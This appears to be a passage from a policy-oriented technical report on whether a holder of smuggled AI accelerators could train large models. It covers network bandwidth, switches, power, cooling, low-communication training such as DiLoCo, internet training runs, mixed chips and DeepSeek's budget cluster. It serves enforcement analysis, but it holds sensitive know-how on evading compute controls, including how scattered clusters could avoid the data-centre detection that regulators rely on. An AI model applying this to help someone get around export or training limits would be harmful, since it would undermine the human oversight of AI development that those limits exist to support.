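| Tensor parallelism, 237 GB | 0.5 s | 3.7 s | 4.7 s | 190 s | 1,900 s |
| Pipeline parallelism, 8.6 GB | – | – | 0.17 s | 6.9 s | 69 s |
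| Data parallelism, 12.6 GB | – | – | 0.25 s | 10 s | 100 s |

### Training without NVLink

Tensor-parallel traffic is difficult to carry because of its timing as well as its volume. Each accelerator takes part in about 500 exchanges per step, and it usually can't start its next calculation until the exchange is over. Meta therefore kept tensor parallelism inside the server, where NVLink handles the traffic in half a second per step. Gradient averaging can tolerate a slower network, because the software can send one layer's gradients while it is still calculating another's.

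Over PCIe the same traffic would take 3.7 seconds and lengthen the step from 6.2 to about 9.4 seconds, so the cluster would run at two-thirds of its normal speed at best. *The Life of a Token* (2026) estimates that PCIe protocol overhead is roughly 5 to 10 percent of the data sent, and warns that traffic between accelerators may have to share its path with processors, storage and network cards. Communication can easily become the main constraint in such machines. In tests on four A100 cards joined by PCIe, *CFP* (2025) found that communication was the main reason some ways of dividing a model ran faster than others.

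This matters mostly to people who start with loose cards, since servers built around H100 modules already have NVLink. The card version, the H100 NVL, has 94 gigabytes of memory and a bridge that links it to a neighbouring card at up to 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Traffic to any other card in the server has to use PCIe.

A small cluster of cards could use tensor parallelism only between bridged pairs and split the model into 64 pipeline stages instead of 16. With 1,024 cards, there would be only eight copies of the model, each processing 256 sequences per step, which is enough to keep pipeline idle time at or below 25 percent. With 16,384 cards, each copy would process only 16 sequences per step, and the stages would be idle most of the time. The longer pipeline would also require each card to hold about four times as many activations, so the cards would probably have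 to recompute some of them. Whichever method the holder chose, 1,024 cards would probably train at half to two-thirds the speed of 1,024 accelerators in NVLink servers.

### Slow links are worst for large clusters

Ordinary office equipment runs at 1 gigabit per second, and 10-gigabit equipment is cheap and common. If each of the 16,384 accelerators had a 10-gigabit link, gradient and pipeline traffic would add about 17 seconds to a 6-second step. Even if the software could send all of this traffic during the calculations, the step would still take 17 seconds, the time the link needs to carry it. Without any overlap, the cluster would run at about a quarter of its normal speed, and the 67-day run would take eight months. At 1 gigabit per second, it would take more than five years.

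The smaller cluster would lose much less speed on slow links. It sends nearly as much gradient data per accelerator, 11 gigabytes, but only once every 100 seconds instead of once every 6. It also has enough sequences to keep the pipeline busy without splitting the pipeline into extra pieces, which limits pipeline traffic to 17 gigabytes per step. On 10-gigabit links, the gradient and pipeline traffic together would add about 23 seconds to each step, so the cluster would keep roughly 80 percent of its speed. On 1-gigabit links, it would keep about 30 percent.

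Extra accelerators therefore add little speed without a network to match. At 400 gigabits per second, Meta's cluster is 16 times as fast as one with 1,024 accelerators. At 10 gigabits it would be about five times as fast, and at 1 gigabit not quite twice as fast. More accelerators shorten the calculation but hardly reduce the gradient data that each one has to send.

These figures assume the same batch of 16.8 million tokens and links that all run at their full rated speed, which real networks don't achieve. A larger batch would give the accelerators more to do between exchanges, but beyond a certain size the extra text teaches the model little. Low-communication training reduces gradient traffic by having the copies exchange updates only occasionally. It doesn't reduce the tensor or pipeline traffic inside each copy, so every copy still needs a reasonably fast network of its own.

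### Counting switches and cables

In a full-bandwidth network, all accelerators can send at full speed at the same time, whichever accelerators they are sending to. Each 64-port switch in the bottom layer uses 32 ports for accelerators and 32 for the layer above, so 1,024 accelerators need 32 switches at the bottom. The second layer needs 16 switches, with all their ports facing down, for a total of 48. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a reference design for H100 clusters, lists the same number. The switches need 2,048 links, half between the servers and the bottom layer and half between the two layers.

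Two layers of 64-port switches can join at most 2,048 accelerators. A larger cluster needs a third layer, which raises the network's cost per accelerator. For 16,384 accelerators, Nvidia lists 1,280 switches and 49,152 cables, or three cables per accelerator instead of the two in a two-layer network. If every link were optical, about 98,000 cable ends would have to connect to transceivers, although some transceiver modules serve two links.

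The switch in the Peking University contract, an Nvidia QM9700, can connect 64 accelerators, or eight servers, at full speed. Nvidia's *Major Components* specifies 48 of these switches for a cluster of 127 servers, and another 16 for a separate storage network.

However, training doesn't need full bandwidth everywhere, and Meta didn't provide it. Meta grouped its accelerators into pods of 3,072, with full bandwidth inside each pod. The links between pods had only a seventh of the capacity needed for all accelerators to send at once, and Meta arranged the work to minimize traffic between pods. Its speed of 400 trillion operations per second therefore already reflects this reduced bandwidth. Applying the same ratio to the top layer of Nvidia's design cuts the number of switches by about a third.

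Giving each server one 400-gigabit link instead of eight saves far more. The network then connects 2,048 servers instead of 16,384 accelerators, so two layers are enough. But the eight accelerators in each server have to share the link, so gradient and pipeline traffic takes 3.4 seconds per step instead of 0.4. Each step would last about 9 seconds if the software overlapped none of this traffic with computation.

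| Network | Switches | Links | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 accelerators, full bandwidth | 1,280 | 49,152 | about 6 s |
| 16,384 accelerators, top layer at one-seventh | about 840 | about 35,000 | about 6 s |
| 16,384 accelerators, one link per server | 96 | 4,096 | 6 to 9 s |
| 1,024 accelerators, full bandwidth | 48 | 2,048 | about 100 s |
| 1,024 accelerators, one link per server | 6 | 256 | 100 to 104 s |

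The last row is the most relevant to smuggling. Someone with 128 complete servers could, in theory, connect them with six modern switches and lose less than 5 percent of their speed. A shortage of switches is therefore unlikely to stop them, but it could seriously limit someone with 16,384 accelerators who could obtain only a few switches at a time. It would limit a state that makes its own network equipment less, and slower switches would be adequate for much of the traffic.

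The thinner designs are more prone to congestion. When two large flows of data take the same path, both slow down, and in synchronous training the other accelerators have to wait. To prevent this, Meta divided the traffic between each pair of accelerators into 16 flows, wrote software to spread them over different paths, and installed switches with large buffers to absorb bursts. Chu and colleagues still saw gradient traffic interfere with pipeline traffic when they scaled up. A holder without experienced network engineers would probably get less than the calculated speed.

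### Electricity

At 700 watts each, the accelerators in Meta's run could draw 11.5 megawatts. The servers need nearly twice as much, because they also have to power processors, memory, network cards and fans. Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* gives a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for a DGX H100. For the whole cluster this comes to

2,048 × 10.2 kilowatts ≈ 21 megawatts.

This calculated figure is an upper limit, but it agrees well with an independent one. SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* puts the capacity of Meta's full 24,000-accelerator cluster at 30 megawatts, which scales to 20.5 megawatts for 16,384 accelerators. Cooling requires additional power. If it added 20 percent, for example, the site would need 25 megawatts.

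By the same calculation, the servers of a 1,024-accelerator cluster draw 1.3 megawatts. That is far too much for a house or an ordinary office, but many factories and small data centres use more. A small group without money or premises would be unable to find a site with enough power, but a company that already runs a data centre would have little difficulty. A supply of 21 megawatts usually requires a dedicated connection to the high-voltage grid, and therefore a utility's cooperation. Arranging this is routine for a state, or for a large company with its government's support.

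Nvidia's *Electrical Specifications* also calls for batteries and generators behind every power feed, and notes that a DGX H100 needs at least four of its six power supplies to run. Each supply delivers 3.3 kilowatts, so three provide 9.9 kilowatts, just short of the server's maximum. If a building had only two feeds, each connected to three of a server's supplies, it would lose its servers whenever either feed failed. A cluster can still train without backup power or extra feeds, but every outage will send the run back to its last checkpoint and add to the wear on the equipment.

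### Swings in demand

Synchronous training puts an unusual strain on the power supply because thousands of accelerators run at nearly full power while calculating, then drop back together while they wait for data. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power draw falls by about 80 percent almost instantly. If all 16,384 accelerators did this at once, demand would fall by about 9 megawatts. With 1,024 accelerators, it would fall by about 0.6 megawatts.

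Meta reported instant fluctuations in power demand "on the order of tens of megawatts", which stretched the limits of the power grid. The arithmetic suggests that the largest of these came from entire jobs starting or ending, which adds or removes the whole load of 20 megawatts or more, rather than from the pauses within each step. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that demand at newer and larger sites can change by tens to hundreds of megawatts per second when a job starts, saves a checkpoint or recovers from a fault.

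The frequency of a power swing matters as well as its size. Power lines and generators have natural frequencies, and a load that rises and falls at one of them can cause resonance, in which the oscillation builds up. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that most of the power variation in a large job on H100 servers was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Long transmission lines can resonate below 1 cycle per second, and neighbouring generators can oscillate against each other at 1 to 2.5. The shafts of large turbines have natural frequencies from about 7 cycles per second upwards, and prolonged resonance there can fatigue or even break the shaft.

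Utilities have already seen some of these effects. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes several cases from the American utility Dominion. A year of its measurements contained a regular oscillation of 0.4 cycles per second, which engineers at first mistook for a grid stability problem. In another case, an area full of data centres produced an oscillation of nearly 15 cycles per second for about two hours. The responsible facility's owner traced it to the backup power units, so AI training was not the direct cause.

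A smuggled cluster is unlikely to destabilize a national grid. Choukse and colleagues cite a faulty power plant in Florida that caused a power oscillation of about 200 megawatts in January 2019 without serious disruption. The swings from a single step of Meta's run would be about a twentieth as large. The danger is greater on a small or isolated grid, or on a site's own generators, where even the 1,024-accelerator cluster could repeatedly cut its power draw by nearly half faster than an engine can respond.

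Choukse and colleagues tested or simulated three ways to smooth the load. The simplest is to give the accelerators meaningless arithmetic to do while they wait. Their program, Firefly, slowed training by less than 5 percent, but it wasted energy, and a crash in the filler work could also crash the training run. According to SemiAnalysis, engineers in the industry had already used the same method, through a software setting named "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup".

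Nvidia built a similar function into the GB200, but not the H100. The chip itself keeps its power from falling below a chosen floor. In a simulation based on a real training job, setting the floor at 90 percent of maximum power increased energy use by 10.5 percent. The function can also wear out, so the GB200 keeps a lifetime count of its use. Choukse and colleagues consider its expected lifespan reasonable compared with the accelerator's typical five years, but they had no long record of use to confirm it.

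The third approach stores energy in each rack while the accelerators wait and releases it while they calculate. This wastes little energy but requires extra equipment. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply that also works at the rack level. When the rack's power use drops suddenly, the power it draws from the grid falls over tens of seconds.

Someone with H100s could use filler arithmetic to smooth out power swings without buying anything, though this would slow the run slightly and raise the electricity bill. Power swings are therefore a nuisance for a smuggled cluster but are unlikely to stop it.

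### Cooling

Fans cool DGX-type H100 servers by blowing room air over the components. A rack of these servers in Nvidia's reference design draws more than 40 kilowatts, which is high for an ordinary server room but manageable with strong air conditioning. An operator who can't cool full racks can put fewer servers in each and use more floor space. If cooling is imperfect, the chips slow down before they stop. Meta's training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because the accelerators lowered their clock rates in the midday heat.

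Rack-scale systems don't allow this kind of compromise. A single GB200 or GB300 NVL72 cabinet draws well over 100 kilowatts. Fans would have to push about 6.6 cubic metres of air through the cabinet every second to remove 120 kilowatts of heat, if the air warmed by 15 degrees Celsius. Less than 2 litres of water per second would remove the same heat with the same temperature rise. These systems therefore pump liquid through metal plates on the processors, and the building needs pumps, pipes, heat exchangers and a way to release the heat outdoors.

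Whoever installed the GB300 rack in Shanghai would have needed a data centre with a liquid-cooling system, or the skill to build one. Liquid-cooling equipment is a standard industrial product, so a state or an established data-centre company could install it. A group with a single rack and a rented warehouse probably could not, and would be better off with nine ordinary eight-accelerator servers.

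## Experiments in training over slow links and on mixed chips

On 1-gigabit links, the 16,384 accelerators in Meta's Llama 3 run would need about 100 seconds to average their gradients after every 6-second step. Since 2023, researchers have shown that low-communication training, in which groups of accelerators exchange updates only occasionally, avoids most of this delay with a small loss in quality. In 2026, scattered participants used such a method to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Most of these methods require each group to hold and train a complete copy of the model, so they help the owner of several small clusters much more than the owner of many isolated chips.

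### Many local steps, then one exchange

Most of this research builds on DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described a loop with two optimisers. Each group runs the inner one by itself, and the outer one combines the groups' work:

1. All *k* groups start from the same parameters, *w*(old).
2. Each group trains its copy on its own share of the text for *H* steps, without contacting the others.
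3. Group *i* arrives at parameters *wᵢ* and calculates how far it has moved, *dᵢ* = *w*(old) − *wᵢ*.
4. The groups average these differences: *D* = (*d₁* + *d₂* + … + *d_k*) / *k*.
5. The outer optimiser treats *D* as if it were a gradient and updates the shared parameters.
6. Every group copies the new parameters and starts again.

If the outer optimiser simply subtracted *D*, the result would be the average of all the copies. Douillard and colleagues got better models by adding momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates forward:

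*v*(new) = *μ* × *v*(old) + *D*

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × (*D* + *μ* × *v*(new))

Here *v* is a running total of past differences, *μ* determines how quickly they fade, and *η* is the size of the outer step.

Each exchange is about as large as one ordinary gradient exchange, but it happens only once every *H* steps. In Meta's run, each accelerator would send 12.6 gigabytes per step to average 16-bit gradients, or about 16 gigabits per second. With an exchange every 500 steps, the average falls to

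12.6 gigabytes / 500 ≈ 25 megabytes per step,

or 33 megabits per second, which a home internet connection can often carry. The saving doesn't extend to traffic inside a copy of the model, so each group still needs a proper network of its own.

The 2023 experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the largest model had only 400 million parameters. In the main test, eight workers trained a 150-million-parameter model and exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 from ordinary training with the same compute and data. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent. Going from 8 to 64 workers used eight times as much compute but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

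### Spreading out the exchange

The original method reduces average traffic but not peak traffic. At each exchange, every group still has to send a full set of differences at once and sit idle until the result arrives. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) divided the model into fragments of three layers and exchanged one fragment at a time. They also let the groups continue training while the data travelled, and rounded each transmitted number to 4 bits.

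The researchers tested this with two groups, on models of up to 4 billion parameters. In the longest comparison, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens ended with a loss (the prediction error that training is meant to reduce) of 2.45, the same as with ordinary training. The groups exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. Exchanging data every 100 steps instead of every step cut the total by a factor of 100, and sending 4 bits instead of 16 cut it by another factor of 4. By the paper's calculations, training over a 1-gigabit link would take 1,097 hours with the ordinary method and 8.75 with the new one. Over an infinitely fast link, it would take 6.75 hours. The new model scored slightly better on two tests of common-sense and scientific reasoning and about 2 points worse on a third.

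The outer optimiser also needs memory for the shared parameters and *v*. Douillard and colleagues calculate that this adds two-thirds to the memory needed for the parameters and the inner optimiser's data. Keeping it all in HBM would be a serious burden, because the owner can't enlarge an accelerator's HBM. But the accelerator needs only one fragment at a time, and the rest can stay in the server's ordinary memory. This reduces the extra HBM needed for a 100-billion-parameter model to about 2 percent.

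The method is also more delicate than these results suggest. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), which presents a later variant, tested overlapping training with communication without dividing the model into fragments. Two such runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model diverged, meaning that the loss rose and didn't recover, after about 500 and 900 steps, even though the researchers had checked the details with the inventors of Streaming DiLoCo. Someone copying the method from published papers should therefore expect some failed runs.

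### The price of more groups

The best controlled evidence on quality comes from a Google study, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). It compared ordinary training with DiLoCo, which exchanged updates every 30 steps, on models of nine sizes from 35 million to 10 billion parameters. The table gives the difference in loss, where a plus sign means DiLoCo did worse.

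| Model size | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The separation harms larger models less, but with four groups this improvement stops at about 4 billion parameters. That could be because Charles and colleagues predicted the training settings for their two largest models instead of searching for the best ones.

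A 1 percent difference in loss matters because loss falls very slowly as models grow. By the study's formula for ordinary training, cutting loss by 1.1 percent takes a model about 12 percent larger, which needs roughly 26 percent more compute if the training text grows in proportion. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) derives a larger penalty from the same study, with eight groups needing about 1.5 times as much compute as one to reach the same quality. If every further eightfold increase in groups multiplies the compute by the same factor, 64 groups need 2.25 times as much as one, and 10,000 groups need about 6 times as much. Nobody has tested this relationship at such scales, but it gives a rough estimate of the extra compute needed when a stock of chips is scattered.

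Charles and colleagues also simulated how much bandwidth larger models need between sites. To keep accelerators busy 95 percent of the time while training Llama 3 405B, ordinary training needs about 324 gigabits per second. Exchanging updates every 100 steps reduces this to 34, and every 300 steps to 13. DeepSeek-V3 needs about twice as much, because it has more parameters to exchange and does less arithmetic per token. At 50 percent utilisation, with an exchange every 100 steps, Llama 3 needs only 2 gigabits per second and DeepSeek-V3 about 4. These figures don't include the savings from Streaming DiLoCo. In that method's own simulations, a 100-billion-parameter model reached 95 percent utilisation with 1 to 5 gigabits per second.

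### Groups that don't wait

In both versions of DiLoCo, a group that breaks down can still delay the others at the next exchange. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) removed this dependence. Each group trains continuously and sends fragments to a central program on ordinary processors, which combines whatever has arrived. The program can proceed with a single group's update, but it usually waits briefly for others if this won't slow training. A group that has been offline copies the current state and rejoins.

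The team tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, which matched the quality of models trained the ordinary way. It also simulated hardware failures, assuming that each chip stopped once a year. With 1.2 million chips in eight groups, a cluster using the new method would spend 88 percent of its time on useful work. Ordinary training would manage 58 percent, even with software that could drop failed machines and continue. The gap was smaller at 150,000 chips, where ordinary training reached 88 percent and the new method 98 percent, so the owner of a few thousand accelerators would gain much less. The main benefit at that size would be that the run could continue after losing a whole site or server room.

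### Training runs over the internet

Public demonstrations have tested these methods on real connections with unreliable participants. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 H100s in 14 servers. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the servers trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges and that each exchange took 8.3 minutes, so the accelerators were computing 82 percent of the time. The model was weak for its size, about as capable by Epoch AI's measure as a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model trained with similar compute. The slow links therefore probably did less harm than the small total amount of training.

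Covenant-72B is the most important of these runs for judging a smuggled stock of chips, because each participant used at least one complete server of eight B200s. The software accepted updates from up to 20 participants per round, and from 17 on average, so about 160 accelerators were working at any time if nobody contributed more than the minimum. Participants joined and left freely, and at least 70 took part at some point during the run.

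To reduce traffic, each participant sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. Each change took up 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position. Compared with sending every change as a 32-bit number, this saves a factor of

(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146.

The software stored the unsent remainder and added it to later updates, so small changes were delayed rather than lost. Participants trained for 20 minutes per round, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, which gives a utilisation of 94.5 percent.

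Lidin and colleagues report this 70-second timing for servers limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but the numbers are hard to reconcile. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it would take more than two minutes and downloading the other 19 updates would take another ten, so utilisation would be about 62 percent. The reported timing would make sense if the limits applied to each accelerator rather than each server. Either way the run was practical, but it may have needed connections of several gigabits per second.

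Covenant-72B did about as well as comparable models trained in ordinary data centres. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, it scored 67.1 percent. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, scored 65.6, and K2, an open 65-billion-parameter model, scored 65.5. Covenant-72B did worse than both on two tests of common-sense reasoning. Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as many tokens, but Covenant-72B's data was newer and probably better, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the slow links.

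Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues took a different approach in *Agora* (July 2026). They trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model, Pluralis-8B, on machines that each held only a slice of it. Their system divided the layers into seven stages and assigned each stage to many machines, most of which had consumer graphics cards. It compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold and routed each batch of text through whichever machines were available. Over 40 days, 330 machines contributed, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times. The final loss was close to that of a reference run in a data centre.

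| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Operations | Efficiency | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² | 82% of time computing | 32.7% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | not stated | 2.9 × 10²³ | not stated | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | about 160 B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ | 94.5% of time computing | 67.1% |
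| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines in total | 2.6 × 10²² | 63% of a central H100 run | not stated |

The operation counts use six operations per parameter per token. A large training run over the internet can fail to produce a useful model. Lidin and colleagues tested a version of Consilience, a run by the company Nous Research, and it did no better on MMLU than random guessing among four answers, though they describe the project as unfinished.

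### Why these runs are so small

Even Covenant-72B used only about a seventh as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and an eightieth as much as Llama 3 405B. It would fall under the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute behind leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which was still in training at the time, did not change that ratio much.

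Limited bandwidth only partly explains why training runs over the internet have stayed small. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years without any special method, but it thinks existing techniques could support far larger runs than anyone has attempted. It considers hardware the main obstacle, because volunteers and small companies are unlikely to gather as many accelerators as a leading developer this decade. The compute used in internet runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, internet runs would take another five and a half years to catch up.

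That obstacle doesn't apply in the same way to someone who already has the chips. The batch of servers that prosecutors say reached China in spring 2025 would contain roughly 16,000 accelerators, a hundred times as many as Covenant-72B used. Pluralis-8B is an even clearer case of limited hardware. It processed about 170,000 tokens per second, which takes

6 × 8.6 billion × 170,000 ≈ 8.8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

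At the speed Meta achieved, 22 H100s could do this. Three ordinary servers would have matched the entire network.

A state would also have better connections than these volunteers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Large technology companies link such sites with dedicated optical fibre. A government with a few smuggled clusters could do the same on a smaller scale, but a private owner would probably have to rent a commercial connection.

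### Joining different kinds of chip

A smuggled stock may contain A100s, H100s, H200s and several types of Blackwell chip. If the software gives each chip the same amount of work in synchronous training, the fast ones wait for the slow ones. One B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so in a cluster with equal numbers of each, every pair would have the capacity of 3.5 H100s but use only 2, or 57 percent of it.

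Engineers can avoid most of this loss by giving the faster chips more layers of the model. In *H2*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips of four types from different makers. The chips ranged from less than half to nearly twice the speed of an A100, and had from 32 to 96 gigabytes of memory. The researchers' software measured how quickly each type processed a layer, then took only seconds to find a division of layers that balanced the work without exceeding any chip's memory.

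Tang and colleagues compared the mixed cluster with the combined speed of four separate clusters, each with 256 chips of one type. When every cluster processed 2 million tokens per step, the mixed one reached 77 percent of that speed. When they raised its batch to 8 million tokens, the total for the four clusters, it reached 104 percent. The larger batch gave the pipeline more sequences to process, so the chips spent less time idle.

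A mixed cluster can exceed 100 percent because its chips compensate for one another's weaknesses. Chips with plenty of memory took the early stages of the pipeline, which store the most activations. Faster chips with less memory took the later stages and no longer had to recompute activations. But the comparison overstates the benefit of mixing, because the fastest chips had so little memory that, on their own, they had to move data to the server's ordinary memory and trained more slowly than two of the other types. Mixing chips that already train efficiently on their own would probably bring no such gain.

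In a test with 1,408 chips of two types, giving each stage the same number of layers made every training step 26 percent longer. Replacing direct transfers between chips with ordinary network software, which copies data through each server's main memory, made each step 10 percent longer. All of these tests used a fast data-centre network, so they don't show that chips of different types can share one copy of a model over slow links.

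Other research has tried slower links between machines with different chips. *HETHUB* (2024) describes a cluster of 768 accelerators from AMD and another maker, with 200-gigabit links between machines of the same type and 25-gigabit links between the types. Only pipeline traffic, which is lighter than the other traffic within a copy of the model, had to cross the slow links. *ETH* (2026) extends this idea to mixtures of A100s and RTX 3090 gaming cards, and to three versions of the Chinese Ascend 910B. Mixing Nvidia generations should be easier than mixing manufacturers, because Nvidia chips share programming tools and communication software. Tang and colleagues had to write a common layer for both and check that small differences in rounding did not disturb the training.

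A simpler solution with DiLoCo is to keep the chips within each group uniform and let the groups differ. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team tried this with two types of Google's TPU accelerators, four groups of each, on a 2-billion-parameter model. The slowest groups were 18 percent behind the fastest, and the team added a further random variation of 10 percent. When the groups waited for one another, they spent 84 percent of their time on useful work. When they didn't wait, this rose to 100 percent and the model's quality stayed about the same. Without the brief delay to collect more updates, the model's average score on image tests fell from 37 to 26.

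An H100 and a B200 differ by much more than 18 percent. The owner could compensate by putting more H100s in a group, so that all groups take about the same time per step. Larger differences may also be tolerable, since Avraham and colleagues found in tests with 1-billion-parameter models that training could work despite tenfold differences between machines. Mixing generations should therefore slow training modestly and require a good deal of engineering work from an experienced operator, but it is unlikely to prevent training.

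### What a scattered stock could train

The size of the largest group limits the size of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, and before counting activations, each group needs at least this many servers with eight H100s:

| Model size | Memory for one copy | H100 servers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 0.5 terabytes | 1 |
| 72 billion (Covenant-72B) | 1.2 terabytes | 2 |
| 405 billion (Llama 3) | 6.5 terabytes | 11 |
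| 671 billion (DeepSeek-V3) | 10.7 terabytes | 17 |

Newer servers lower these numbers. Covenant-72B fitted a full copy on one server with eight B200s, partly by moving data out of HBM when it wasn't in use.

Spreading chips across small clusters restricts the size of the model before it wastes most of the compute. The 1,024 H100s discussed earlier could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in two years if nothing broke. If the owner divided them into eight clusters of 16 servers, each cluster would have just enough memory to hold Llama 3 405B. By Epoch AI's estimate, the run would then be only as effective as one with 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in a single cluster, which is still more than five times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. If the owner divided the chips into 64 pairs of servers, the run would be as effective as one with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, but each pair could hold a model of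 only about 70 billion parameters. To use two years of compute, the owner would have to train that model on about 62 trillion tokens, four times as many as Meta used for Llama 3 405B. That much good text would be difficult to find, and such a small model would improve less with each additional token.

These estimates go well beyond the experiments. The controlled comparisons stop at 10 billion parameters, and only Covenant-72B has shown that about 20 groups can train a much larger model. It was a single run, with no identical data-centre run for comparison. Training a 405-billion-parameter model in eight groups is a reasonable extrapolation, but it would be the first run of its kind.

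Small owners could in principle get around the memory limit by sharing one copy of the model. In *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026), well-equipped participants each trained a full copy, while weaker ones jointly trained another, each running one pipeline stage. The compression this required caused little loss of quality. Pluralis-8B shows that such an arrangement can work over the internet for weeks. However, that model has only 8.6 billion parameters, and a single H100 server can train a model of that size on its own. Nobody has shown that the arrangement works for a model ten times too large for one server.

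An owner whose chips are all in one building has little reason to accept any of these compromises, since a few switches can connect 1,024 accelerators well enough for ordinary training. The methods matter more if the chips belong to several organisations, or if no available site has enough power for all of them. They also matter for enforcement because, as Epoch AI points out, many proposals for regulating AI assume that large training runs need large data centres, which governments can find.

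### Reinforcement learning over slow links

Reinforcement learning, which developers use after the main training to improve a model's reasoning, puts much less load on the network than the training described so far. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely. The machines that write the answers are running inference. They need regular copies of the latest parameters, but they send back only text and don't have to exchange gradients.

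They can also work with slightly outdated parameters. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the model that writes the answers is often two to five updates behind the one in training, so the machines can keep working while new parameters are being sent. Prime Intellect did this over the internet in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part, and the machines writing answers used four times as much compute as those doing the training. The software also discarded sets of answers that had all received the same score, because these don't show which answers are better. This further increased the share of the work spent on writing answers.

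About 80 percent of the compute in such a run could therefore come from machines with no fast connection to one another. Each machine needs much less memory than it would for training, because it stores 2 bytes per parameter instead of 16, plus working space for the text. A 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes, which fits on one H100, and sending a new copy over a 1-gigabit-per-second link takes about nine minutes. Llama 3 405B would take up 810 gigabytes, which would require two H100 servers, and each new copy would take nearly two hours to send. Larger models therefore need either faster links or less frequent updates.

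For the owner of a scattered stock, this makes improving an existing model much more practical than training a new one. One well-connected group could do the training while isolated servers generated the answers. Developers publish capable models that could serve as the starting point. INTELLECT-2 began with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Dividing the work this way also weakens Scher and Thiergart's idea of allowing inference while blocking training through limits on bandwidth, because a machine that appears to be running a finished model may be producing training data for the next version.

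Reinforcement learning still benefits from a good cluster. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2, in a central facility.

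## Clusters built with restricted parts or little vendor support

DeepSeek trained its early language models on a cluster of about 10,000 accelerators that lacked most of the fast links in Nvidia's standard design, so a strong engineering team can do without much of the standard equipment. It is harder to judge whether such a team can also do without the chipmaker's help, because the teams that have described their clusters in most detail all received some.

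### Ten thousand cards in ordinary slots

DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the investment firm behind it, built the Fire-Flyer 2 cluster in 2021, before the United States restricted exports of the A100. They could have bought better parts but chose cheaper ones to save money. Anyone starting with loose cards would have to build a similar cluster. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes servers with eight A100 cards in ordinary PCIe slots. At first these servers had no NVLink, and all eight A100s shared one 200-gigabit network card. Nvidia's comparable server, the DGX A100, connects its eight A100s with NVLink and has nine network cards.

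With a single link per server, a conventional three-layer network would have needed 200 switches. DeepSeek used only 122 by building a separate two-layer network for each half of the cluster and adding a few links between them. Its scheduling software let only one job at a time run across both halves, and only one pair of servers in that job exchanged data over the connecting links.

| | Fire-Flyer 2 | Nvidia's DGX A100 design |
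|---|---|---|
| Switches for 10,000 accelerators | 122 | 1,320 |
| 16-bit matrix arithmetic per accelerator | 220 trillion operations/s | 263 trillion operations/s |
| Power per server | 2,500 watts | 4,200 watts |
| Cost of servers (relative units) | 11,250 | 19,000 |
| Cost of network (relative units) | 350 | 4,000 |
| Total cost (relative units) | 11,600 | 23,000 |

Fire-Flyer 2 cost half as much as the standard design and used 40 percent less power per server. The claim that it was about 80 percent as fast is less well supported, because it rests mainly on a test of matrix multiplication. Each accelerator does that work by itself, so the test shows little about how the missing links between accelerators affect speed.

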